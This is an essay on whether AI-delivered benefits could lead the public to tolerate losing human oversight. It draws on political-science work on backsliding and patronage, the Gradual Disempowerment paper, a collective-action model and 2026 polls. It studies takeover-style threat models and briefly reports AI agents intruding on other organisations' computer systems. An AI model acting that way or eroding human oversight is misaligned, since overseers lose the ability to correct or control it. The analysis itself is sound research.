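# Whether AI-delivered abundance could buy public tolerance for lost human oversight

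## The question and the political precedent behind it

Elected leaders who weakened courts, parliaments and the press have often kept winning votes while they delivered growth, jobs and payments to households. If artificial intelligence makes goods cheaper, services better and transfers larger, will people similarly accept losing control over the systems and institutions that govern them? Political scientists have studied the older bargain for decades, but claims about the AI version are mostly predictions, and much of the argument about them depends on how similar the two cases are.

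In a hypothetical city, the benefits office takes eleven weeks to decide a claim for housing support and wrongly rejects about one claim in eight. The city hands the decisions to an AI system. Claims then take an afternoon, wrongful rejections nearly stop, and the council raises the payments because the office costs much less to run. For two years, four senior caseworkers can still reopen any file and reverse the result. They do so less and less, since the system is usually right and checking a file properly takes days. One retires, two transfer, and when the fourth leaves, the city does not fill the post. No claimant complains, because most of them have never received so much money from the office or received it so quickly.

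### Losing oversight, and not resisting the loss

The city has lost human oversight, the practical ability of people to understand, overrule, redirect or stop what AI systems do. Operators have this ability when they can halt a system or reverse a decision, as the caseworkers could. The public also has it if people can change the system's rules by voting out the council, winning in court or getting a legislature to pass a new law.

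Oversight can survive at one of these levels and be lost at the other. Voters in the invented city keep every formal power they had, and a new council could order human review tomorrow, but it is less clear that anyone could carry out the order, because the people who knew how to judge a file have gone. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the same difficulty, in which officials may not understand the AI systems running key services well enough to change what those systems do. Conversely, an engineer at a private supplier may be able to switch a system off while the people who live with its decisions have no say.

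Acquiescence means not resisting such a loss, and the claimants' silence could reflect approval, tolerance in return for benefits, or resignation. Those who approve may think the system decides more fairly than the caseworkers did, and would want to keep it even if the payments fell back to their old level. Those who tolerate it would rather have a person in charge but let the matter go because the money is good. Those who are resigned dislike the change but say nothing because they doubt that objecting would achieve anything.

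Public tolerance is bought only when people give it in return for benefits. The sociologist Max Weber drew much the same distinction a century ago, in a passage that Tannenberg, Bernhard and colleagues (2019) quote in *Regime Legitimation Strategies (RLS), 1900 to 2018*. He distinguished obeying a ruler out of belief in the ruler's right to command from staying loyal out of material self-interest or submitting from helplessness.

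Even people who build AI can be resigned to losing human control. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who expected superintelligent AI to rule humanity permanently. He called this "not my preferred outcome" but could see no alternative. He took consolation in the thought that everyone might otherwise die, not in the prospect of cheaper services.

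One way to tell these attitudes apart is to ask what would happen if the benefits shrank. Purchased tolerance should shrink too, but approval need not, and neither should resignation, since it never depended on the money. So a survey in which people seem untroubled by automation is little evidence of whether benefits bought their tolerance, unless the survey also varies what they get in return.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. People exert some of that influence deliberately, when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have influence because states and firms need their labour, taxes and cooperation, and so have reason to keep them reasonably content. Replacing people with AI weakens both kinds of influence.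 In the paper's milder scenario, citizens might see less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient public services, while elections continue but decide less and less. The paper argues from incentives and does not measure how far the process has gone. 80,000 Hours takes the argument seriously but is "very uncertain" how likely the various scenarios are.

### How elected leaders remove checks and stay popular

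Much of the vocabulary for the political precedent comes from Bermeo (2016), who defined democratic backsliding in *On Democratic Backsliding* as the "state-led debilitation or elimination" of institutions that a working democracy depends on. Taken literally, this includes military coups. But she found that open-ended coups, sudden suspensions of the constitution by elected presidents and blatant election-day fraud had all become rarer since the Cold War, while slower methods had spread. The term now mostly means the gradual weakening of democratic institutions by officeholders, usually while elections continue.

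The slow method that matters most here is executive aggrandizement. An elected leader, called an aggrandizer, legally removes checks on their own power one at a time through a referendum, a new constitutional assembly, a parliamentary majority or a compliant court. Because each change comes from a vote or an elected official's decree, the leader can present it as the will of the people.

In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won growing shares of the vote in 2007 and 2011 while passing laws that exposed journalists to prosecution. A 2010 referendum let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. After another law in 2014, more than three thousand sitting judges lost their posts within six months.

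In Bermeo's account, President Rafael Correa's redistributive programmes in Ecuador led to unprecedented falls in poverty and inequality. Over the same years, Correa sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess, made journalists legally liable for reports not deemed true and verified, and changed the rules for allocating seats. His party won 73 percent of the legislature in 2013. It is unclear how much the programmes contributed to that result, because Correa was also running against parties that corruption had already discredited, under electoral rules he had rewritten.

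Popularity is only part of why resistance tends to be weak. Bermeo points out that few people will march over the make-up of an electoral commission, and that when judges and journalists protest, the government can call them special interests or relics of a discredited order. Slow erosion also lacks a single event to rally against. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard, 2021), which draws on sixteen cases, lists the main causes as polarization, the ruler's control of the legislature, and the incremental nature of the abuses, which divides and disorients the opposition. None of this requires anyone to have been paid. The invented city also had no single event to rally against, because the council never voted on whether to stop overruling the machine.

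### Patronage, welfare and performance

A government can hand out money with or without a threat attached. *Brokers, Voters, and Clientelism* (Stokes, Dunning and colleagues, 2012) uses two tests to classify how benefits are given out. The first is whether public rules decide who gets a benefit, in practice as well as on paper. The second is whether people lose the benefit if they vote the wrong way.

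Programmatic welfare passes the first test and does not depend on how anyone votes. Mexico's Progresa programme paid cash to 2.5 million families under a formula set out in the federal budget. Its conditions concerned school attendance and medical checkups, and a mother who voted for the opposition kept her payments.

Patronage works differently. A political patron gives material benefits in return for support and threatens, openly or implicitly, to withdraw them. (Stokes and colleagues call this exchange clientelism and keep "patronage" for benefits to a party's own members.) The recipient expects to lose the benefit if she withholds support or obedience, so she has reason to comply even if she feels no gratitude. A good deal of ordinary favouritism falls between patronage and welfare, in which a government steers money to friendly districts and hopes for goodwill, but does not penalise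 anyone who takes the money and votes for someone else.

Venezuela shows how precise the targeting can become. Before the 2004 vote on whether to recall President Hugo Chávez, the government sharply raised social spending and compiled a database of more than 12 million voters. Local party activists could search it by name to see who had signed the petition against him. Stokes and colleagues linked part of the database to their own survey and found that 25.4 percent of loyal voters had taken part in two targeted education programmes that paid cash stipends, compared with 11.3 percent of everyone else.

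The gap barely changed when the researchers compared people of similar age, sex, education and neighbourhood, though they could link only about a quarter of their respondents to the database. They measured who received money, not how many people changed their vote to get it. The favoured group had already sided with Chávez, so this kind of patronage may do more to keep supporters than to win over critics.

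Performance legitimacy is the acceptance of a government because of what it delivers rather than how it was chosen or is checked. Scholars disagree about whether this counts as legitimacy. Tannenberg and colleagues explain that sceptics who follow Weber see it as mere support, since compliance that rests on rewards lasts only as long as the rewards do. The political scientist David Easton called support given in return for met demands "specific" and contrasted it with "diffuse" support, a reservoir of goodwill that helps people tolerate decisions they oppose. Other scholars think a lasting understanding between rulers and ruled about living standards can give a government the right to rule.

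The dispute matters for AI because it affects how easily the public might lose patience. If abundance earns only specific support, one bad year could be enough. If it builds lasting goodwill, people might tolerate a great deal before they object.

Leaders who expand their own power rarely justify their rule only by what they deliver. In a survey by Tannenberg and colleagues, country experts reported that Russia's government had increasingly based its claim to rule on the person of the leader over recent decades. They also reported that Hungary's government made more nationalist and conservative claims during years when democracy there was weakening. The ratings cover what governments claim, not whether citizens believe it, but they are a reason for caution about the precedent. A voter in Budapest or Moscow may have backed the government because of the economy, nationalism, the leader or the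 lack of a credible alternative, and the election result looks the same in every case.

### The two bargains side by side

The comparison below sets the bargain that aggrandizers offer beside the one that AI might bring about.

| | Political bargain | Supposed AI bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Who provides the benefits | A leader or party that claims the credit | Many firms and public agencies at once |
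| What people receive | Jobs, cash, public services, a growing economy | Cheaper goods and services, higher incomes, transfers |
| What people give up | Independent courts, a free press, a fair contest for office | The ability to understand, overrule, redirect or stop AI systems |
| What enforces the exchange | Under patronage, fear of losing the benefit; otherwise goodwill | No patron's threat; dependence on the service and the cost of going without it |
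| Whom people can blame | The leader and the ruling party | No one in particular: suppliers, officials and earlier governments each had a part |
| How people can undo it | Vote the leader out while elections still count, then restore the institutions | Retrain staff, rebuild institutions and accept worse service meanwhile, if enough know-how survives |

"Bargain" fits the right-hand column only loosely, because nobody in the invented city made the claimants an offer or asked them to give anything up. The word is still useful because a person's tolerance can depend on a benefit without a deal. If a claimant would have objected at the old level of payments but does not object at the new one, the increase is the reason for her silence.

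The column also describes AI benefits that arrive without a patron, but the technology doesn't guarantee that. A government that controls the transfers could tie them to loyalty, and it would hardly need party activists to look people up in a database. AI would then be a new tool for the old exchange of benefits for loyalty. The case in the table is harder to judge. No patron sets conditions, the public has no single leader to turn against, and restoring oversight would depend on recovering lost skills as well as on elections. Each of these differences could make people more or less acquiescent than they were under Chávez or Correa.

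People who have thought about the AI version give four broad answers. Some expect the public to acquiesce in return for the benefits, since each replacement of a person by a machine brings an improvement people feel and a loss few notice. Others expect the public to refuse, and can cite a Blue Rose Research poll of about 2,000 Americans, described in *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026), in which 68 percent wanted humans to make all major decisions. A third group thinks accepting would be reasonable, because people could flourish in a society that benevolent AI systems manage better than human officials ever did. A fourth replies that the benefits would not last, because a state that no longer needs its people's work or taxes has little reason to keep paying them.

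## The case that benefits will buy acquiescence

People who expect the public to accept the exchange argue that AI will improve government in ways people notice, while the same changes will weaken people's control over government in ways they mostly won't notice. People will never have to consider the gain and the loss as a single choice, so they could accept the exchange without being lazy or easily fooled. Kulveit and colleagues supply most of this reasoning, though they never describe the benefits as buying public tolerance.

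### How a better-run state weakens its citizens

Governments depend on workers, soldiers and officials as well as voters. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people have gained a lot from this, because the need for educated workers and motivated armies pushed states to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup.

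The paper gives three reasons why governments will replace these people with AI: rivalry with other states, cheaper and faster administration, and tighter control. AI systems that work as intended don't build their own power bases, take bribes or defy authority out of personal conviction. A city that replaces a clerk with AI therefore removes someone who might want fifty dollars to process a file, but who might also refuse to cut off a dissident's benefits.

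The other benefits in the paper have similar drawbacks. Crime falls because AI helps the police predict it, but a system that can predict a burglary may also predict a demonstration and let the police stop it before it starts. Tax revenue rises as AI produces more of the economy's output, and the government depends less on what its citizens earn. Services speed up because officials no longer work through each file, but an oversight board may then need another AI system to explain why a decision was made. Parliament still passes the laws, but its members ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means.

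If AI's benefits and the loss of human oversight come from the same change, voters can't accept one and refuse the other unless someone deliberately builds a safeguard and pays for it. This is a stronger claim than that prosperity distracts people. But the two can sometimes be separated. A city could use AI to spot bribes and leave the decisions with its clerks, which would prevent much of the corruption while keeping the people who might say no. In such cases the argument depends on incentives. Clerks are slow and expensive, and a government under competitive pressure will want to stop paying for them.

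Transfers can deepen the problem. If AI takes over most paid work, an obvious remedy is to tax the profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then rely on the state instead of the economy for their livelihood. Citizens who live on public payments lose their economic influence over the government, which gains control over their income. It could attach conditions to the money, which would be patronage again, or it could stop paying, as it would under the "intelligence curse" argument.

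### Why nobody objects along the way

In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer while their share of influence shrinks. Growth and apparent prosperity could mask the shift. It would also be hard to see because modern states have always needed human work, and hardly anyone knows from experience how much protection they would lose if that need disappeared.

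The gains also tend to come before the losses. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise as AI takes over the early tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last ones. The model illustrates one possible path and is not a forecast, but people living through the period of rising wages would correctly believe, on good evidence, that automation was making them richer.

The harms of losing human oversight come late and affect few people at a time. In the invented city, claimants noticed the faster payments in the first week. But the absence of a caseworker matters years later, to people harmed in ways the system can't detect, and most residents will never meet any of them.

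Each staff cut also looks harmless by itself. When the city has four caseworkers who rarely reverse a decision, going down to three changes almost nothing, and the same is true of going from three to two. The council never compares having no caseworkers with having the original four, because the cuts are spread over several budgets and each smaller staff comes to seem normal.

Personal AI agents show how such a baseline might move. OpenAI's Dots, which keep working on tasks after the user closes the app, can buy things through a digital wallet. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and total, then approves each purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects that people will eventually "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits such as a spending cap.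 Someone who has approved two hundred purchases without finding a mistake will compare full delegation with the nuisance of one more scan, not with doing her own shopping, and she may well be right to delegate.

Baselines take time to shift, however, and there may not be much time. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with nearly all of the paper but warns that "gradual" could mean a handful of years. In that case most people would remember how things worked before, and the losses would come soon enough after the gains for people to connect the two. People might therefore notice a fast change more easily, though it might also be harder to stop.

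### What the paper claims about consent

According to Kulveit and colleagues, firms adopt AI to stay competitive, states to keep up with rivals, and individuals because it helps them. They do not claim that the public would agree to losing oversight. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and answer "Not necessarily," mainly because pressure in one area spreads to others. For instance, firms that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on influencing politicians and public opinion.

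A public that objected strongly might therefore still lose. The paper is good support for the prediction that oversight will shrink, but only indirect support for the prediction that benefits will lead people to tolerate this, because its mechanism would work just as well on a resigned public as on a contented one.

Mowshowitz gives human choice a larger role, writing that "we voluntarily grant them more and more power". He also doubts that laws requiring human oversight would help much, because reviewers have little reason to overrule a system when they know it judges better than they do and that they may lose their jobs if they slow it down. He puts less weight than Kulveit and colleagues on the link between paying taxes and having a say. He thinks it matters more that ordinary people can currently strike, rebel or withhold their work, and that governments know it.

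Part of Mowshowitz's essay answers the economist Tyler Cowen, who, as Mowshowitz reads him, assumes that people will control the AI systems they own. Mowshowitz expects many owners to let their systems run on their own, because a firm whose AI needs permission to act will lose to a firm whose AI doesn't. These owners would give up control "voluntarily" only in a weak sense, since they would do it mainly because their competitors already had.

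### Tocqueville's guardians

The fear that people might lose their freedom to a government that looks after them is much older than AI. In 1840, the French political thinker Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in *Democracy in America* that democratic nations had less to fear from tyrants than from guardians. He imagined a crowd of equal, separate people, each absorbed in small pleasures and a few friends and relations, living under a power that is "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild".

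This power provides for people's security, manages their main concerns and even divides up their inheritances. It resembles a parent, except that it keeps people in childhood instead of preparing them for adulthood. It seldom forces anyone to do anything. It covers society with small, complicated rules, and people use their own judgement less and less because they have little occasion to.

Tocqueville thought such a regime could keep its elections. People "want to be led, and they wish to remain free", and voting satisfies both wishes because they can console themselves that they chose their guardians. If he was right, the same person could easily tell a pollster that humans must stay in charge and still hand more decisions to machines.

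He also worried more about government control of small matters than of large ones. A government that demands obedience only on a few great occasions shows its power rarely and to few people, while control over minor affairs reaches everyone every day. Such control doesn't provoke a revolt, but it wears people down until they stop exercising their will. People who have lost the habit of running their own lives then choose their rulers badly. AI systems that handle bills, bookings and benefit claims would manage minor affairs of this kind.

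History since 1840 only partly supports Tocqueville. Democracies have built administrations far larger than any he knew, with pensions, health insurance and many small, complicated rules, and their voters still throw governments out. He also did not expect the arrangement to last. He called it a "short-lived monster" that would end either in freer institutions or in submission to a single master. The guardian he described was a central government, which people could at least identify, whereas AI services come from many suppliers.

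Tocqueville adds to the argument from incentives that people's character may change, so that those who could object stop wanting to. They might first acquiesce in exchange for comfort, but their acquiescence would continue after the comfort ended. If the payments shrank, people out of the habit of governing themselves would be poorly prepared to do anything about it.

### What people already hand over

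The most concrete evidence for this view is how people already use AI. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. Asking a chatbot a question gives away little control, so the use of personal agents, which act on a user's behalf, is more revealing.

Meta released its agent, Muse, on September 8, 2026. It can browse the web, send emails and book travel, and it can also order groceries and call customer service, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). Six weeks after the launch, Meta's chief executive told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent, and that a quarter of them used it daily (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026). He said shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200,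 and that the volume was so far above expectations that Meta had to work with the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week.

OpenAI's always-on AI agents, called Dots, used to require a subscription starting at $100 a month for personal accounts (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* are mostly chores. A Dot can watch an internet bill for an unexpected increase and look for a better deal, or search several websites for an apartment. It can also notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and, once the user approves, start a refund request.

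These figures are stronger evidence of how readily people delegate ordinary decisions to a convenient service than of their willingness to give up oversight. Setting up an agent is not the same as relying on it, and about 2.5 million of the 10 million are daily users. Those users also keep a good deal of control. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users set for what an agent may do on its own.

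Some of the drawbacks affect people other than the user. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, describes the risk that Muse's memory will take in private information about a user's friends, family and contacts, who never signed up. Osmonbekov describes a more diffuse effect, in which Meta gains influence over which sellers people find and where their money goes as more of them shop through Muse. Neither drawback is likely to matter much to someone deciding whether to let an agent buy the groceries.

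*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested whether students would give up their friends' privacy for a small reward. It was part of a project that gave MIT undergraduates $100 each in bitcoin, and 3,108 students took part. The researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered a randomly chosen group a free pizza in return. Students could protect their friends by entering invalid addresses. The pizza offer sharply reduced the share who did so, regardless of how much they had said they cared about privacy.

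The students also had to choose a digital wallet, and the wallets differed in how well they hid transactions from companies, the government and the public. The researchers listed the wallets in random order, and this small change affected which one students adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information also made students more willing to give up private data. Telling them more about the trade-offs did not bring their choices closer to their stated preferences.

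To those who expect acquiescence, this result looks like a small-scale example of the whole problem, because people say they value a protection and then give it up for a pizza. However, the students who accepted the pizza were mostly giving up their friends' privacy, not their own. And if a wallet's place in a list can change which one people choose, that choice is poor evidence of how much they value privacy.

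*Designing Consent*, a field experiment that randomized the design of cookie banners, raises the same doubt. Users accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the banner did not steer them. Moving an option behind extra clicks strongly shifted what people chose, and many closed the banner without choosing, which left the decision to whoever had set the default.

People may also disclose information because they can't tell what they are risking. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) reports an online field experiment in which uncertainty about the risk explained people's seemingly inconsistent choices. Uncertainty about the political risk is surely greater, because a student can roughly imagine what might happen to a friend's email address, while a Muse user has no way to estimate how her grocery orders will affect anyone's ability to overrule AI systems in ten years.

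### Why mass adoption may not be a sale

The main objection to the behavioural evidence is that people can adopt a service without consenting to a political loss. Someone deciding whether to set up an agent has almost no effect on whether humans keep oversight, so she could reasonably set one up even if she knew precisely what was at stake.

Suppose a town of 10,000 people deals with its town hall through an AI service that comes in two versions. One includes human reviewers who can reverse a decision, and is worth $400 a year to each user. The other has no reviewers, is faster and cheaper, and is worth $500. Each person who switches to the second version takes a little funding and practice away from the reviewers. That weakens oversight for the whole town and costs every resident, including the person who switched, three cents a year. The table shows what one resident ends up with.

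| | Everyone else keeps review | Everyone else drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **The resident keeps review** | $400.00 | $100.03 |
| **The resident drops review** | $499.97 | $200.00 |

Whatever the others do, the resident is $99.97 better off if she drops review, because she gains $100 and loses three cents. Every other resident faces the same choice, so they all drop it. Each then has a service worth $500 but loses three cents for each of the 10,000 residents who dropped review, or $300 in total. That leaves each of them with $200, when they could have had $400 by all keeping review. If the council proposed a rule that kept the reviewers for everyone, every resident would have reason to vote for it.

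This is a collective action problem, in which each person does what is best for herself and everyone ends up worse off than if they had cooperated. It can happen even when everyone is careful, well informed and concerned about oversight. Each resident is still $200 better off than with no service, so a survey on whether AI had improved their dealings with the town hall would show strong approval.

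If each switch cost every resident half a cent instead of three cents, the total loss per person would be only $50. Everyone would end up with $450, which is more than $400, so the residents would have good reason to vote the reviewers out. They would then really be trading oversight for benefits. The break-even point is one cent, but all 10,000 people drop review whether the cost is above or below it, so the number of users doesn't show whether dropping review left them better off.

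Mass adoption of AI services may therefore reflect a collective action problem rather than a willingness to accept less human oversight in exchange for the benefits. The 10 million Muse accounts are compatible with both explanations. Distinguishing them would require asking people to choose for everyone at once, in a vote or in a survey that states both the benefit and the loss.

The remedy is harder than the example suggests, because a town council can pass a rule and enforce it, while countries facing much the same choice have no council above them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a limit on AI sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Mowshowitz thinks holding back the use of AI would take even more coordination than halting its development. If some countries give up economic gains to protect their people's influence, the most powerful economies may end up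 being those where people have the least influence. A country that kept its reviewers while its rivals dropped theirs would be in the position of the resident with $100.03.

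## The case that the public will refuse the exchange

Someone who sets up a shopping agent chooses only for herself, but in a poll or an election she can be asked to choose for everyone. When Americans had that choice in 2026, most opposed letting AI run things and wanted to slow AI down. People who expect the public to refuse the exchange see this as evidence that Americans value control for its own sake and distrust both AI and the companies that build it. They also expect the transition to be slow enough for voters to act on these feelings in several elections.

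### Rejecting a future in which AI succeeds

Blue Rose Research asked a representative sample of slightly more than 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI labs describe as success, whereas most polls on AI ask about its dangers or its pace. Teslo reports that 65 percent opposed a world without work, 20 percent welcomed it and 15 percent were unsure. Sixty-seven percent viewed an AI-run future negatively, 59 percent did not want to live in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 72 percent opposed legal rights for AI. Fifty-eight percent said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, though only 45 percent wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all.

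Teslo concludes that people are rejecting "AI gone right" as well as the catastrophes that safety researchers try to prevent. On this reading, people sense, even if they can't name it, that a future where AI goes right would take away the leverage they have through their work and their place in institutions. More money would not answer that objection, because people who live on transfers still depend on whoever pays them.

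The percentages fit other explanations too. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes an earlier Blue Rose survey in which 12,000 Americans considered a world where robots and AI do almost all paid work. Few liked the idea of simply doing what interested them, and the share stayed below 30 percent even among younger people and non-voters, who were the most open to it. Most thought jobs give people dignity and purpose, and they preferred a government jobs guarantee to a basic income. Someone with these views could oppose a world without work but not care much who can overrule an AI system, and a government might win that person over with a guaranteed job.

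The survey result most relevant to oversight is that 68 percent want humans to make all major decisions. But in the invented city, no housing claim was a major decision, so a resident could sincerely hold that view and still not object when the last caseworker left. The headline figures also don't show how many people would change their answer if the question included an offer of, say, twice their present income.

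Blue Rose's possible partisanship is also a reason for some caution. In March 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, criticised an earlier Blue Rose report on AI as a Democratic Party messaging document. According to ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the report's last slide showed that it aimed to find out which rhetoric about AI "increases support for Democrats". This doesn't make the November answers wrong, but it makes other pollsters' findings of similar unease more important.

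### What other pollsters found

Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls on the pace of AI.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January 23–26 | Pace at which the US is using AI | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18 | What US companies should do about the speed of AI research | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
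| Quinnipiac University | September 24–27 | What US companies should do until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov | October 2–5 | Pace at which AI is advancing | 71% too quickly |

Wording probably explains some of the variation. CBS News and Quinnipiac finished their interviews nine days apart, yet the share who wanted companies to stop was 12 percent in one poll and 30 percent in the other. Quinnipiac's options included a reason to stop and a point at which development could resume, while CBS News's included neither. Even so, all five pollsters found a majority in favour of caution. Fox News found one in January, before AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems later that year.

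Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared broader attitudes in five surveys and reached much the same conclusion. He used only surveys that recruit people at random, because polls that anyone can join may be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while the Pew Research Center found 3 percent when it asked a random sample the same question.

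In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. The ratio has risen from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one. Most users first tried AI during those years, which counts against the view that familiarity brings acceptance. Gallup (2026), however, recorded two years of improving attitudes before Americans became less favorable towards AI this year, and the change was largest among young adults.

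The AP-NORC poll is the most direct evidence on control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 of the 2,140 adults surveyed called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting the workforce, and most also rated growing the economy highly. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could call control, jobs and growth all important.

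It matters which humans would have control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. 52 percent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. About 4 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither political party to handle AI.

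People who distrust both companies and politicians might eventually prefer AI to either. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 46 percent of 5,154 adults surveyed had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. In the Quinnipiac poll, only 24 percent had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. The two surveys used different questions and sampling methods, and the Rutgers researchers didn't recruit people at random, so the gap only suggests that distrust of the AI industry won't always lead people to defend human oversight.

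The partisan pattern in the Rutgers results also casts doubt on how firmly people hold these attitudes. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, after the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, confidence had fallen to 44 percent among Democrats and risen to 56 percent among Republicans. Many people may have been judging the government in charge of AI policy more than AI itself.

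A partisan split could weaken resistance, since polarization is one of the main causes of democratic backsliding in the cases Haggard studied. Voters who dislike losing oversight may accept it when their own party is in power and the other party is objecting. For now, Democrats and Republicans largely agree on policy. In the Rutgers survey, 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

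All of these surveys covered the United States. People in countries where trust in government or confidence in AI is higher may well see the exchange differently.

### Using AI without wanting it in charge

Many people who use AI heavily also dislike it. In the Rutgers survey, 72 percent of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024, and 27 percent used AI every day. Among daily users, 48 percent were worried about it, almost the same share as among all adults. The share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 to 30 percent as use spread.

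People seem to distinguish between a tool they use and a system that judges them. The Rutgers researchers asked about decisions on hiring, loans, college admissions, parole and which patients to treat first. In each case, fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI decide unsupervised, and roughly half (45 to 54 percent) would keep AI out entirely. About a third would let AI assist with hiring if a person made the final choice. On this evidence, adoption figures such as the number of Muse accounts are a poor guide to what AI use people would accept from a benefits office.

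A rule requiring a person to make the final decision may protect less than it appears to. The caseworkers in the invented city also had the final say, and they gradually stopped using it. A public that insists on a human signature may still be satisfied with one after the people signing have lost the ability to make the decision themselves.

The gap between what people say and what they do also fits the collective action problem that the town's residents faced. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll of 2,545 adults in which 57 percent said AI was bad for society, but only 49 percent said it was bad for them personally. So at least about 8 percent of adults think AI is bad for society without thinking it is bad for them, and they can use it every day and vote against it without contradicting themselves.

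In the same poll, 62 percent of respondents, including 55 percent of Republicans, saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. This is close to Tocqueville's worry, and the people at risk share it. Seeing the risk may not change anyone's habits, though, since people under 50 were more likely than average to see it.

### A price that few polls mention

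Whether benefits could change these answers depends partly on why people object to AI. Secure incomes and useful work might remove much of the opposition if people mainly fear losing their jobs or falling behind, but higher incomes would reduce it less if people mainly object to machines having authority over them.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) found that voters tended to worry more about AI disrupting the economy than about it escaping human control. It also reports a more favourable overall picture than most pollsters do, with 42 percent of voters expecting AI to be more helpful in future and 39 percent expecting it to be more harmful. Optimism was highest among those who used AI most, which could mean that good experience wins people over or that optimists are quicker to adopt it.

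Some pollsters have come close to asking about a trade. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 percent opposed the idea. But 77 percent of the same sample wanted companies to stop or slow down until someone could evaluate the safety of their systems, so most respondents would have given up little by accepting slower development.

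In a March survey by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 81 percent wanted AI and a human to read medical scans together, even if AI proved more accurate. This is closer to the choice the city faced, because most respondents still wanted a human even if the machine did better. But they could keep the AI's accuracy and add a doctor, and the question didn't mention a longer wait or a larger bill. A harder question would be whether they would pay $200 more per scan, or wait three weeks longer, to keep the doctor.

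In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, majorities accepted the benefits of expert-level and superhuman AI as good reasons to develop it, and the risks as good reasons not to. It is hard to read public concern as a settled refusal when many people accept both arguments and have not had to choose between them.

Most Americans have also not yet seen the benefits they would be exchanging oversight for. Only 34 percent in the ABC poll saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 24 percent expected AI to make government more effective and 31 percent expected the opposite. The claimants in the invented city, by contrast, had seen their wait fall from eleven weeks to an afternoon. Americans may be refusing an exchange whose benefits they don't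 believe in, which is sensible but is weak evidence of how they would respond if the benefits arrived.

Many Americans also want to change the terms of the exchange. Landymore (2026), in *A Majority of Americans Now Support Seizing Wealth From AI Industry*, reports that most would force AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund. In the earlier Blue Rose survey, the most popular answer to who should own robots and AI systems was every citizen, in equal shares. If such a fund only paid dividends, it would share the abundance without changing who controls the companies. If the public could also vote the shares, it would gain some power over them. People who favor public ownership could want either kind of fund.

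### What opposition achieved in 2026

Elections are a better test than polls, because voters have to weigh AI against everything else they care about. Democrats won control of Congress on November 3, and anger over AI data centres helped them in key races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). The same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in exit polls, large majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their own communities.

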